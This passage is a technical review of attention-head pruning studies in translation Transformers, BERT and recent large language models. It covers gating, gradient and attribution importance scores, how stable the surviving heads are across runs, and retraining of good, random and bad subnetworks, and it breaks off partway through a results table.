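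In the main experiment, Voita's group put gates only on the encoder heads and froze all the decoder's weights. Otherwise the decoder could have learned to perform the functions of pruned encoder heads, which might have made those heads look useless. Functions could still move from one encoder head to another.

The decoder also kept all 96 of its heads, so it could still collect information from different parts of the source sentence even if the encoder had done little to combine it. The number of encoder heads a model needs may therefore depend on whether its decoder is intact.

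### How few encoder heads were enough

On the English–Russian subtitles, the model lost only 0.25 BLEU when Voita's group pruned all but four of its 48 encoder heads. On WMT, a model with ten heads left stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. Neither drop is large enough to show a clear loss of quality.

The smallest subtitle model's encoder kept four heads across its six layers, so at least two layers had no attention, and source words could exchange information in at most four.

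Voita and colleagues call WMT the more complex task. Its sentences average 24 tokens, compared with eight in the subtitles. Most related words in an eight-token sentence are close together, so the model has less need for heads that can find a distant subject or object. This may partly explain why the subtitle model needed fewer heads, but the two models' training text also differed in amount and style.

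Both results show that most encoder heads are dispensable once the rest of the encoder can adapt, but we can't identify those heads from BLEU scores alone.

### The roles of the surviving heads

Voita's group labelled the heads that remained in the English–Russian subtitle model at several levels of pruning. When 17 heads were left, about a third of the original total, every role they had identified in the full model was still present. They took this as evidence that these roles are the most important.

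Survival is stronger evidence for some roles than for others. A random choice of 17 heads out of 48 would keep any particular head 35 percent of the time. If three heads shared a role, at least one of them would survive 74 percent of the time, and if five did, 90 percent of the time. Voita and colleagues report that several heads appeared to track the same grammatical relation, so some syntactic roles would probably have survived random pruning too. The survival of the rare-word role is harder to explain by chance because only one head had that role.

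A random choice of heads is also less likely to keep every role than to keep any one of them. Suppose the full model had one rare-word head and five other roles with three heads each. A random choice of 17 heads would keep all six roles only about 6 percent of the time. These head counts are invented, but the low probability suggests that the finding is probably not just due to chance. The calculation also assumes that heads keep their original roles, and in the experiment some did not.

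As the number of heads fell, Voita's group saw roles move between heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations, so some survivors had more than one label. A head can be labeled both positional and verb → subject because the positional test counts every token and permits up to 10 percent exceptions, while the verb → subject test counts only verbs. If one token in ten is a verb, a head could attend to the previous word from every non-verb token and to the subject from every verb, and it would pass both tests.

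This movement complicates the conclusion because Voita's group labelled the survivors after pruning. A survivor with a syntactic role may have had that role in the full model, or it may have acquired it while other heads were being pruned. In the second case, pruning spared a head of some other kind and may have removed the original syntactic one. A chart of the pruned model would look the same either way, so telling the two cases apart would require labelling each survivor both before and after pruning. Voita and colleagues describe the movement but don't report how many heads changed roles.

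If a surviving head takes on a grammatical role that other heads used to have, the role is probably useful for translation, even though no particular head is needed for it. Pruning would then preserve the role but not necessarily the heads that first performed it, so a list of the surviving heads would be little help in identifying which heads performed it in the original model.

### Pruning all three kinds of attention

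In a further experiment, Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of the English–Russian models. They also trained new models from random weights with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. The table gives head counts for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and decoder-to-encoder attention, in that order.

| Training data | Heads kept | Total | BLEU, pruned | BLEU, from scratch |
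|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 29.6 (full model) | |
| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 8 / 13 / 15 | 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 144 | 32.4 (full model) | |
| Subtitles | 27 / 31 / 46 | 104 | 32.24 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 61 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
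| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 28 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

On WMT, the model with 58 heads lost 0.24 BLEU, and the model with 26 heads lost 0.7. On subtitles, the score hardly changed between 104 heads and 28. The smallest subtitle model scored a few hundredths higher than the two larger pruned ones, but differences that small are not meaningful.

The pruned models beat the ones trained from scratch in every comparison. The gap was negligible for the largest models and reached 0.4 to 0.5 BLEU for the smallest. Voita and colleagues note that earlier work on compressing neural networks, including *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same. They suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model starts with only a few. If so, having many heads matters mainly during training, when some happen to develop useful functions that pruning can later preserve.

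That is plausible, but the table doesn't test it directly. The pruned models inherited all their weights from a converged full model, including those of the feed-forward blocks, and then trained for longer. Their advantage could come from any of these differences. A more direct test would be to label the heads of the small models trained from scratch and see whether fewer of them had roles, but Voita and colleagues don't report doing this. The comparison also doesn't show that pruning chose the right heads. Testing that would require comparing the pruned model with one that had the same inherited weights but a random set of surviving heads.

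The role labels also cover little of the model. Pruning removed encoder heads first and was most likely to keep decoder-to-encoder heads, which makes sense because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. In the smallest WMT model, only five of the 26 surviving heads were in the encoder. Voita's group had no role labels for the other 21, so the claim that specialised heads survive applies only to the encoder, which lost the most heads.

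On both datasets, the decoder's self-attention heads survived more often in the lower layers, and its decoder-to-encoder heads survived more often in the higher ones. Voita and colleagues infer from this pattern that the lower layers mostly predict plausible text in the target language and the higher layers mostly relate it to the source. They didn't examine what any individual decoder head attended to.

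Decoder self-attention heads survived nearly as often as decoder-to-encoder heads on WMT, but only slightly more often than encoder heads on subtitles. Which heads survive therefore depends partly on the text the model translates, even when the design and language pair stay the same.

### Whether labelled heads were more likely to survive

Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned and that this directly confirms their importance. *MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* makes the stronger claim that the heads nobody can interpret are exactly the superfluous ones. Both claims require comparing the surviving heads with the pruned ones.

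The experiment provides only half of that comparison. Voita's group show the survivors' roles in a colour-coded chart, but they don't state how many of the pruned heads had roles, and they report no significance test. Every role is still present at 17 heads, but many labelled heads could have been pruned as long as at least one head for each role remained or another head took it over. Because the penalty favours removing duplicates, some labelled heads probably were pruned while others with the same role survived.

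The subtitle model pruned to four heads almost certainly lost some heads with identified roles. The full model had positional heads, a rare-word head and several syntactic heads, very likely more than four in total. All the pruning together lowered BLEU by 0.25, so even if heads with roles last longer than other heads, most of them may be dispensable too.

Each point in the chart is a separate model, trained from the same converged starting point with its own value of $\lambda$, so "last to be pruned" does not refer to a single sequence in which heads close one after another. The four heads that survive a high penalty need not be among the 17 that survive a lower one. A role that appears in every model might belong to a different head each time, especially since roles can move between heads. Voita and colleagues did not remove heads one at a time or by role, so they did not measure the effect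 of losing a particular head.

The evidence about roles after pruning comes from one language pair and one type of text, subtitles. The researchers also labelled heads in the WMT models for Russian, German and French, but they don't report the roles of the heads that survived pruning in those models. The subtitle model may not be typical, because its best verb → subject head was much more accurate than the one in the English–Russian WMT model.

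They also do not report repeated runs. The gates are random during training, so a second run from the same converged model could have closed a different set of heads. If the same heads had survived each time, their roles would be a better guide to what the model needs. If a different member of each group of similar heads had survived in each run, the roles might still have been stable even though the heads changed. The single result reported for each setting is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

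## Pruning by importance score in BERT

The translation experiments did not show whether a second run would keep the same heads. This is easier to test in BERT, because every fine-tuning run starts from the same 144 heads. Prasanna and colleagues pruned BERT in five separate runs for each of nine tasks and compared which heads survived. They ranked the heads with a score, introduced a year earlier by Michel and colleagues, that estimates each head's importance from the finished model. Unlike learned gates, this score needs no further training.

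### Removing one head at a time

Michel and colleagues first masked single heads in trained models and measured the change in performance. They used BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and a large English–French translation Transformer, which has six layers and 16 heads per layer for each kind of attention. They did not retrain either model after removing heads.

Removing a single head usually made little difference. In the translation encoder, only eight of the 96 heads changed the BLEU score significantly at the 1 percent level when removed, and four of those removals raised it. The largest drop was 0.53, from a full-model score of 36.05. About one head in 96 would reach that significance level by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real, but they are small. The effects also carried over to other kinds of text, with a correlation above 0.5 between each model's original results and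 its results on a second, out-of-domain dataset.

They then removed every head in a layer except the best one. BERT's accuracy did not fall significantly for any layer, and the largest drop was just under one percent. But the translation model's score fell by 13.56 BLEU when only one head remained in the last layer of decoder-to-encoder attention.

Both tests change one layer and leave the rest of the model intact. A head can therefore look unnecessary because another head supplies the same information, and removing both might do serious damage. To prune many heads at once, the researchers needed a ranking that covered the whole model.

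### The gradient score

The importance score of head $h$ is the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to its mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over examples. The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if the mask moved slightly away from 1. Pruning moves the mask all the way to 0, so the score is a good guide only if the loss keeps changing at about the same rate:

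$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The importance score would be too low for a head whose output could be halved without harm but not removed. The score is quick to compute, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradients for every head.

The chain rule puts the same score in another form:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

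A head scores highly if its output is large and the loss is sensitive to that output, whether or not the head has a recognisable attention pattern.

The absolute value stops opposite effects from cancelling. If masking a head would raise the loss by 2 on one example and lower it by 2 on another, the average change is zero but the score is 2. The score therefore doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones, so a head that made every prediction worse would score highly and survive pruning.

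Before comparing heads, Michel and colleagues divided each head's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer, as earlier research on image networks had recommended. This keeps a layer with large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it can change which heads survive. Suppose all 12 heads in one layer have a raw score of 1, while in another layer one head has a score of 10 and the other eleven have a score of 1. After division, each head in the first layer gets 0.29, while the eleven lower-scoring heads in the second get 0.09. Pruning therefore removes those eleven first, despite their having the same raw score as the heads in the first layer.

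The researchers removed 10 percent of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring. They could remove about 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's on MNLI before performance noticeably fell. BERT could lose more on other tasks, up to 50 percent on CoLA and MRPC and 60 percent on SST-2. Past these points performance dropped sharply. Voita and colleagues had removed nearly half of the 144 heads in their WMT model with no loss of BLEU, but they kept training the other weights as the gates closed. That training may not explain the whole difference, because their model was also smaller and translated into a different language.

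Michel and colleagues also tried removing heads in the order given by their single-head tests. This worked less well than using the gradient score, even though the tests measure each head's effect and the gradient score only estimates it. They don't explain why. One likely reason is that most heads barely changed BLEU or accuracy when removed alone, so the order among them was largely noise. The gradient score is based on the loss, which is a finer measure because it can change even when no prediction does.

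Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the loss in this way in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*. They masked each head of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in turn and measured how much the loss rose on reasoning problems. Masking a head occasionally caused a huge rise on a few examples, so they took the median over three to five subsets of the data. Their analysis suggests the rankings are less stable without this step. In Llama-3, most heads in layers 15 to 27 scored close to zero.

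Heads become unequal in importance during training. Michel and colleagues pruned a small German–English model after each epoch. In the first two epochs, performance fell steadily as they removed more heads, regardless of the heads' importance scores. From the tenth epoch onwards, they could remove up to 40 percent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 percent of the unpruned model's BLEU score.

### Scores based on attribution and entropy

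The gradient score uses the slope of the loss at a single point, where every head is fully on. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, replaced it with an average over many points. They scaled the attention weights $A$ of a layer up from zero to their normal values in 20 steps, recorded the gradient at each step, and multiplied the average by the weights:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

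$F$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, $\alpha$ is the scaling factor, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The result is a contribution for every pair of tokens. A head's importance is the largest contribution in its grid, averaged over 200 held-out examples.

On four GLUE tasks, the attribution score pruned BERT about as well as the gradient score, and much better than ranking heads by the loss of accuracy. The largest reported gap between the attribution and gradient scores was on MNLI, where accuracy with only 10 percent of the heads left was about 60 percent for attribution and 40 percent for the gradient score. MNLI has three possible answers, so 40 percent is close to guessing.

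Hao and colleagues also showed that a large attention weight does not reliably indicate importance. In one of their examples, the separator token received a lot of attention but contributed almost nothing to the prediction. When they pruned heads by average attention weight, the ranking separated useful heads from useless ones less clearly than ranking by attribution did.

*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combined the gradient score with a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. With half of BERT-base's heads removed, the combined score gave higher accuracy than the gradient score alone on QNLI (82.8 versus 80.8 percent) but lower accuracy on MNLI (78.9 versus 79.5 percent). The spread of a head's attention therefore adds some information on certain tasks, but not on all.

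### How BERT's survivors were chosen

Prasanna and colleagues extended the gradient score to feed-forward blocks by giving each block its own mask. In each round they removed the 10 percent of heads and the one feed-forward block with the lowest scores. They continued while the model kept at least 90 percent of its full performance, then tried removing more heads alone, and finally more blocks alone. They used the same data to calculate the scores, decide when to stop, and measure performance, because they wanted the best set of components for that data.

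A limit of 90 percent of the original score is less strict than it sounds, because a model that always gives the most common answer would already get part of that score. The table compares the pruned models with that baseline.

| Task | Full model | After pruning | Most common answer | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 9% |
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 16% |
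| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 21% |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 22% |
| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 44% |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 60% |

On RTE, the pruned model lost more than half of BERT's improvement over a baseline that always gives the most common answer, so its surviving heads are weak evidence about what the task requires. On WNLI, where the full model did worse than this baseline, the procedure pruned the entire model. This problem affects CoLA, the task most concerned with grammar, much less.

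On average, 49 percent of the heads and 75 percent of the feed-forward blocks survived. When the researchers pruned only heads, just 22 percent of them survived, or about 32 heads instead of 71. More than half of the surviving heads in the main experiment may therefore have been necessary only because some feed-forward blocks were missing. Voita's group left all the feed-forward blocks in place, so their heads were pruned under different conditions from those in the main experiment.

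### Different survivors in each run

Prasanna and colleagues reasoned that if heads survived because of linguistic knowledge from pre-training, mostly the same heads should survive every time.

They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic designed for several people sorting the same items into categories. In this case each run sorts the 144 heads into survivors and pruned heads:

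$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of runs that agree about a head, averaged over all heads. If a head survives in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs agree. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is 0.5 when half the heads survive. Kappa is 1 if the runs agree about every head and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

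The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.32, depending on the task. If half the heads survive in each run, two runs would share 41 to 48 of their 72 survivors. That is more than the 36 expected by chance, but too few for one run's survivors to predict the next run's well.

In a later account of the work, Prasanna and colleagues noted that about 70 percent of heads survived in some runs and not in others. The rest survived every run or none. If a coin toss had decided whether each head survived each run, about 94 percent would have had mixed results.

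The researchers also applied Cochran's Q test and reported that it did not show the five sets of survivors to be significantly similar. Kappa is better evidence, and this result adds little to it, because Cochran's test detects differences in how many heads survive each run, not which ones, and no result of the test could establish that two sets are similar.

Prasanna and colleagues attribute the instability to the distribution of the scores. In the first round of pruning on CoLA, most heads had low and roughly equal scores, so removing any one of them would have had about the same effect. Small differences between runs then determine which heads fall below the cut-off, particularly if several heads can perform the same function.

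The same explanation may resolve a disagreement about whether related tasks share important heads. Hao and colleagues found that heads' importance scores were highly correlated between MNLI, RTE and MRPC, which all require comparing two sentences, but that the important heads for SST-2 were different. Prasanna and colleagues found no such grouping among surviving heads. MRPC and QQP are both about paraphrases, yet MRPC shared fewer surviving heads with QQP than with MNLI. Correlations depend heavily on the few heads with very high scores, while the overlap between survivors depends on the many heads near the cut-off. Related tasks could easily share their highest-scoring heads but differ in which heads near the cut-off survive.

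Even if the surviving heads had been stable, that alone would not have shown that linguistic knowledge matters. Prasanna and colleagues also pruned individual weights, removing those closest to zero anywhere in the model. The remaining weights were nearly the same for every seed and similar across tasks. Prasanna and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the pre-trained weights, which largely determine what survives, and not to anything the tasks have in common.

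Head pruning can also give stable results. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reported highly consistent surviving heads across five seeds in Llama-3.2-1B. The task, completing sentences in which one person gives something to another, was much narrower than any in GLUE. The seeds also changed only the starting values of the masks, whereas each BERT run produced a differently fine-tuned model.

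### What the most reliable survivors attend to

Even if most survivors change from run to run, the few that always survive might be the ones with linguistic roles. Prasanna and colleagues tested this on the super-survivors, the heads that survived in all five runs for a task. They trained a small image classifier to sort attention maps into the five types Kovaleva's group had defined, and ran it on 100 examples per task. They counted only heterogeneous maps, which fit none of the simple shapes, as potentially linguistic.

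They ran the analysis twice, first with ordinary attention weights and then with a correction proposed by Kobayashi and colleagues. A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while a noun has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 1. The separator contributes 0.06 and the noun 0.10, although the separator has six times the weight. The corrected maps show these products instead of the weights. The classifier's F1 score was 0.81 on ordinary maps and 0.74 on corrected ones.

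The correlation between being a super-survivor and having a heterogeneous map was practically zero (0.015 for ordinary attention and 0.025 for corrected attention). On ordinary maps, the super-survivors had more block patterns (attention to whole sentences) and vertical patterns (attention to special tokens and punctuation) than BERT's heads in general.

Classification errors would weaken a real correlation, but with an F1 score of 0.74 or more, they would not reduce a strong one to almost nothing. The number of heads is a bigger limitation. With 144 heads, a correlation of 0.015 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.18, which rules out a strong preference for heterogeneous heads but not a modest one.

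The shape of an attention map is also a crude sign of a head's linguistic function, as Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge. The super-survivors had unusually many vertical maps, and some of those heads could be syntactic, like BERT's best head for finding objects. Running Voita's parser-based test on the surviving and pruned heads would have checked this more directly.

Diagonal maps matter more for the comparison with translation. Prasanna and colleagues found that on most tasks, 30 to 40 percent of the super-survivors' corrected maps were diagonal, meaning that the head attended to the previous or next token. They did not count these maps as linguistic, and said that having so many among the important heads seems redundant. Voita and colleagues would have called such heads positional, which is one of their three interpretable roles, so by their definition about a third of BERT's super-survivors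 were interpretable.

To tell whether diagonal heads were more likely to survive than others, we would have to compare that figure with their share of all 144 heads. Prasanna and colleagues report a correlation only for heterogeneous maps. Their result is therefore evidence against the idea that pruning favors heads with complex, possibly syntactic patterns, but it doesn't contradict the finding that positional heads tend to survive.

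Prasanna and colleagues also suggest that BERT's components may differ in what they contain, but that the importance scores may not be sensitive enough to detect the differences. They add that combinations of heads could hold linguistic information that no single head shows.

### Heads that attend to the first token

In BERT, the most reliable survivors leaned towards special tokens. In recent language models, heads that attend mainly to a special token are among the easiest to remove. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, studied heads that put most of their attention on the marker that opens every input. Their score for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is the average weight on that first token, over all $T$ positions in the text:

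$$S^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha_{t,0}^{(\ell,h)}$$

Softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. Sok and colleagues argue that the opening marker is a convenient place because it has no meaning and never changes. They removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Removing a head with a high first-token score hardly changed accuracy, while removing one with a low score had more varied effects and sometimes clearly reduced accuracy.

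The researchers then pruned the highest-scoring heads without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent, Gemma-3-4B's average on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. Qwen3-4B's average fell from 0.649 to 0.643, but its accuracy on grade-school maths problems dropped from 86 to 32 percent. Either some of the pruned heads help when a model has to write out a solution, or small errors build up over many generated words.

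The contrast with BERT may come from the direction of attention. In the newer models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector can't contain anything about the text that follows. A head that attends only to this token passes on the same information whatever the text. BERT's tokens can attend in both directions, so its special tokens can collect information from the whole input, and for classification its output layer uses the first token's vector. A head that attends to special tokens in BERT could therefore pass on a summary of the sentence, although Clark's finding that attention to the separator barely affects the loss suggests that many such heads do not.

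Sok and colleagues chose heads by their attention and then measured the damage from pruning, while Prasanna's group chose heads by their importance and then examined their attention. A vertical map in BERT can also indicate attention to punctuation, which the first-token score does not measure.

Sok and colleagues suggest that diagonal heads may be redundant too. These heads attend to the current token, so they bring in nothing from the rest of the text. Voita's positional heads attend to neighbouring tokens, so the suggestion is not evidence against them. Sok and colleagues based the suggestion on looking at attention maps and did not test it by pruning.

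### Whether different criteria pick the same heads

If several pruning methods agreed on which heads to remove, it would be easier to regard importance as a property of the heads. Sok and colleagues compared the heads chosen by their first-token score with those chosen by two common criteria. One ranks heads by the size of their weights, and the other multiplies that size by the size of the inputs the weights receive. For each pair of methods, the table gives the number of heads both pruned divided by the number at least one pruned. All figures are for a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent, at which two random choices would score about 0.07.

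| Model | First token vs weights and inputs | First token vs weights | Weights and inputs vs weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

An overlap score of 0.44 means that two sets of equal size share about 61 percent of their heads. The first-token score and the criterion that includes inputs therefore overlap far more than chance would predict. The first-token score and weight size overlap very little, and in Llama-3.1-8B barely more than chance.

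*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that first-token attention worked as a sign of a useless head mainly in the Llama and GPT-2 families, and that other models needed different measures. Even when each measure's threshold was set to flag about 10 percent of heads, the measures flagged different ones.

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient score with steadiness, meaning how little a head's attention changes from one input to another. In a 144-head language model trained for the study, the steady heads mostly spread their attention widely and gave less weight to nearby tokens than other heads in the same layers did. With the same amount of training text, the model predicted text better after the removal of the heads with the lowest gradient scores than after the removal of the steadiest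 heads, so the two criteria picked different heads. Li and colleagues conclude that steadiness shows which heads could use a fixed attention pattern, but is not a general guide to which heads to remove.

The choice of data also affects which heads survive. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) trained gates on the heads of GPT-2-XL while keeping all its other weights fixed. Training on Wikipedia text left 471 of the 1,200 heads, and training on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, left 642. The paper reports that the two sets differed but not by how much. Given their sizes, they could have shared no heads, or the larger could have contained all of the smaller.

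In models that write out their reasoning, the ranking of heads can change even when the data stay the same. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, scored each head in four small models by how much replacing its output with its average raised the loss. Measuring the loss on the final answer produced a very different ranking from measuring it on the reasoning, with rank correlations between 0.12 and 0.35. The reasoning has usually already stated the final answer, which makes the answer so easy to predict that removing a head barely affects the loss.

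Mishra pruned 12 to 13 percent of the heads in the two smallest models, using each ranking in turn. Accuracy on maths problems was 28 and 32 points lower with the answer-based ranking than with the reasoning-based one. The results for the two larger models varied too much to show which ranking was better. This choice did not arise in the BERT studies, because a classifier makes only one prediction per example.

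## Retraining good, random and bad subnetworks

If each fine-tuning run of BERT keeps a different set of heads, many sets may do the same work. Prasanna and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of subnetwork on their own: components that survived pruning, random components, and components that pruning had removed. On some tasks all three learned almost equally well, and on others the surviving components did far better.

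### Building and retraining the subnetworks

Each subnetwork was a set of heads and feed-forward blocks, with the rest of the model masked:

- A good subnetwork contained the components that survived pruning by importance score.
- A random subnetwork had the same size, but the researchers drew its components at random from the whole model.
- A bad subnetwork contained components that pruning had removed. Where there were too few of these, the researchers added randomly chosen survivors until the size matched.

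They first tested each subnetwork without retraining it, by masking everything else in the fine-tuned model. Then they reset it to its pre-trained weights and fine-tuned it again with the other components still masked. They did this for five random seeds per task.

Two features of the design favoured the good subnetworks. Prasanna and colleagues tested these subnetworks on the same examples they had used to choose them. They also retrained each one with the random seed that had produced it, so its new output layer started from the same values as before. They describe the good subnetworks as the best match for a particular seed. Because of these advantages, a win for the good subnetworks is weaker evidence that the choice of components matters than a tie is evidence that it doesn't.

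### Scores after retraining

Without retraining, the good subnetworks did best, scoring 0.76 on MNLI against 0.64 for random subnetworks and 0.60 for bad ones. The procedure partly guaranteed this, because pruning stopped before the good subnetwork fell below 90 percent of the full model's score.

Retraining removed much of the gap. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five runs. It leaves out WNLI, where pruning removed the whole model.

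| Task | Full model | Good | Random | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.84 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.05 |
| QNLI | 0.92 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.12 |
| SST-2 | 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| CoLA | 0.56 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.41 ± 0.11 |
| QQP | 0.91 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.11 |
| STS-B | 0.89 | 0.75 ± 0.23 | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.21 |
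| MRPC | 0.84 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.68 ± 0.14 |
| RTE | 0.63 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

Averaged over these eight tasks, the good subnetworks scored 0.76, the random ones 0.73 and the bad ones 0.69. On MNLI and SST-2, all three kinds scored within three points of each other. The bad subnetworks fell behind most clearly on QNLI and STS-B.

Each average covers only five runs, and the scores vary widely. On MNLI, the good and bad subnetworks have the same average, but a real difference of about six points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The clearest gap between good and random subnetworks, on QNLI, is only five points, no larger than the spread of the random subnetworks' scores.

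Some of the averages may also include failed runs. Prasanna and colleagues point out that BERT sometimes fails to learn a small dataset at all. The random subnetworks' result on CoLA, 0.42 ± 0.23, is what four runs at 0.52 and one at zero would give. If so, a typical random subnetwork did as well as a good one, and the eight-point gap came from a single failure. The individual scores would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only averages and spreads.

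Doubling the bad subnetworks' training from three passes through the data to six did not improve their average score over all nine tasks, which went from 0.682 to 0.679.

### Older networks and random weights

Prasanna and colleagues judged the bad subnetworks' performance by comparing it with the baselines published with GLUE. These include BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time in both directions. One version uses GloVe vectors, which give each word the same representation in every sentence. Another uses ELMo vectors, which come from a pre-trained recurrent model and depend on the surrounding words.

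The researchers also gave BERT random weights, pruned it at random to the size of a bad subnetwork, and fine-tuned what was left.

| Task | Bad subnetwork | BiLSTM + GloVe | BiLSTM + ELMo | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| QNLI | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SST-2 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| CoLA | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| STS-B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

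Across all nine tasks, the bad subnetworks averaged 0.67, about the same as the two BiLSTMs (0.66 and 0.68). Prasanna and colleagues call the bad subnetworks highly trainable, and on MNLI they clearly are. But on QNLI and SST-2 they did no better than BiLSTMs, which BERT had already outperformed, so their scores on those tasks show little about what the discarded parts of BERT contain.

BERT with random weights is a better comparison, because the architecture is the same. It averaged 0.52, about 15 points less than the bad subnetworks. On CoLA it learned nothing, while the bad subnetworks reached 0.41. Pre-training therefore left something useful even in the subnetworks that were supposed to be worst.

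### How many survivors the bad subnetworks contain

The bad subnetworks also contain survivors, possibly many. If nine of BERT's 12 feed-forward blocks survive pruning, a bad subnetwork of the same size also needs nine blocks. Pruning removed only three, so the other six, two thirds of the bad subnetwork's blocks, must be survivors.

In general, if a share $p$ of the components survives, pruning removes a share $1-p$. When $p$ is more than one half, the bad set is short by $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ and has to fill the gap with survivors. As a share of the bad set, that is at least

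$$\frac{2p-1}{p}$$

Prasanna and colleagues report that 49 percent of heads and 75 percent of blocks survived on more than half of the tasks. The number that survived on a single task was often higher, particularly for heads. The next table gives the results of applying the formula to the average counts for five tasks.

| Task | Surviving heads (of 144) | Surviving blocks (of 12) | Survivors among the bad set's heads, at least | Survivors among its blocks, at least |
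|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 92.2 | 10.8 | 44% | 89% |
| MNLI | 95.0 | 8.4 | 48% | 57% |
| QNLI | 85.2 | 8.8 | 31% | 64% |
| STS-B | 76.8 | 7.4 | 13% | 38% |
| SST-2 | 67.0 | 7.8 | 0% | 46% |

On CoLA, nearly 90 percent of the bad subnetwork's blocks had to be blocks that survived pruning. A random subnetwork would have about 90 percent, so the three kinds of subnetwork barely differed in their blocks. The tie on MNLI is also less surprising because about half of the bad subnetwork's components were good. SST-2 is the fairest test of the heads because its bad subnetworks could consist entirely of pruned heads. They still scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the good ones.

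These percentages assume that the researchers matched the numbers of heads and blocks separately, but the paper states only that the subnetworks had the same size. One block has 24 times as many weights as one head, so matching the total number of weights could have produced a different mixture of heads and blocks. The overlap on CoLA would still be large, since its survivors hold about four fifths of the weights in BERT's heads and blocks.

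In an earlier version of the paper, Prasanna and colleagues also tried bad subnetworks with no survivors. These did worse than the topped-up ones and scored almost zero on CoLA. But they were also smaller. On CoLA only about 52 heads and two blocks were left, so the low score could come from having too few components, whichever ones they were.

### The much smaller super-survivor subnetworks

One way to reduce the overlap is to use smaller subnetworks. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with good subnetworks made up only of super-survivors, the heads and blocks that had survived in all five runs for a task. They built the bad subnetworks from the components least likely to survive and drew the random ones from components in neither group.

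They concluded that on six of the nine tasks the bad and random subnetworks did nearly as well as the super-survivors. They therefore thought that unique linguistic information was not the reason the super-survivors had survived. The table gives the retrained scores for all nine tasks, along with the score from always choosing the most common answer.

| Task | Super-survivors | Good | Random | Bad | Most common answer |
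|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 40 heads, 4 blocks | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
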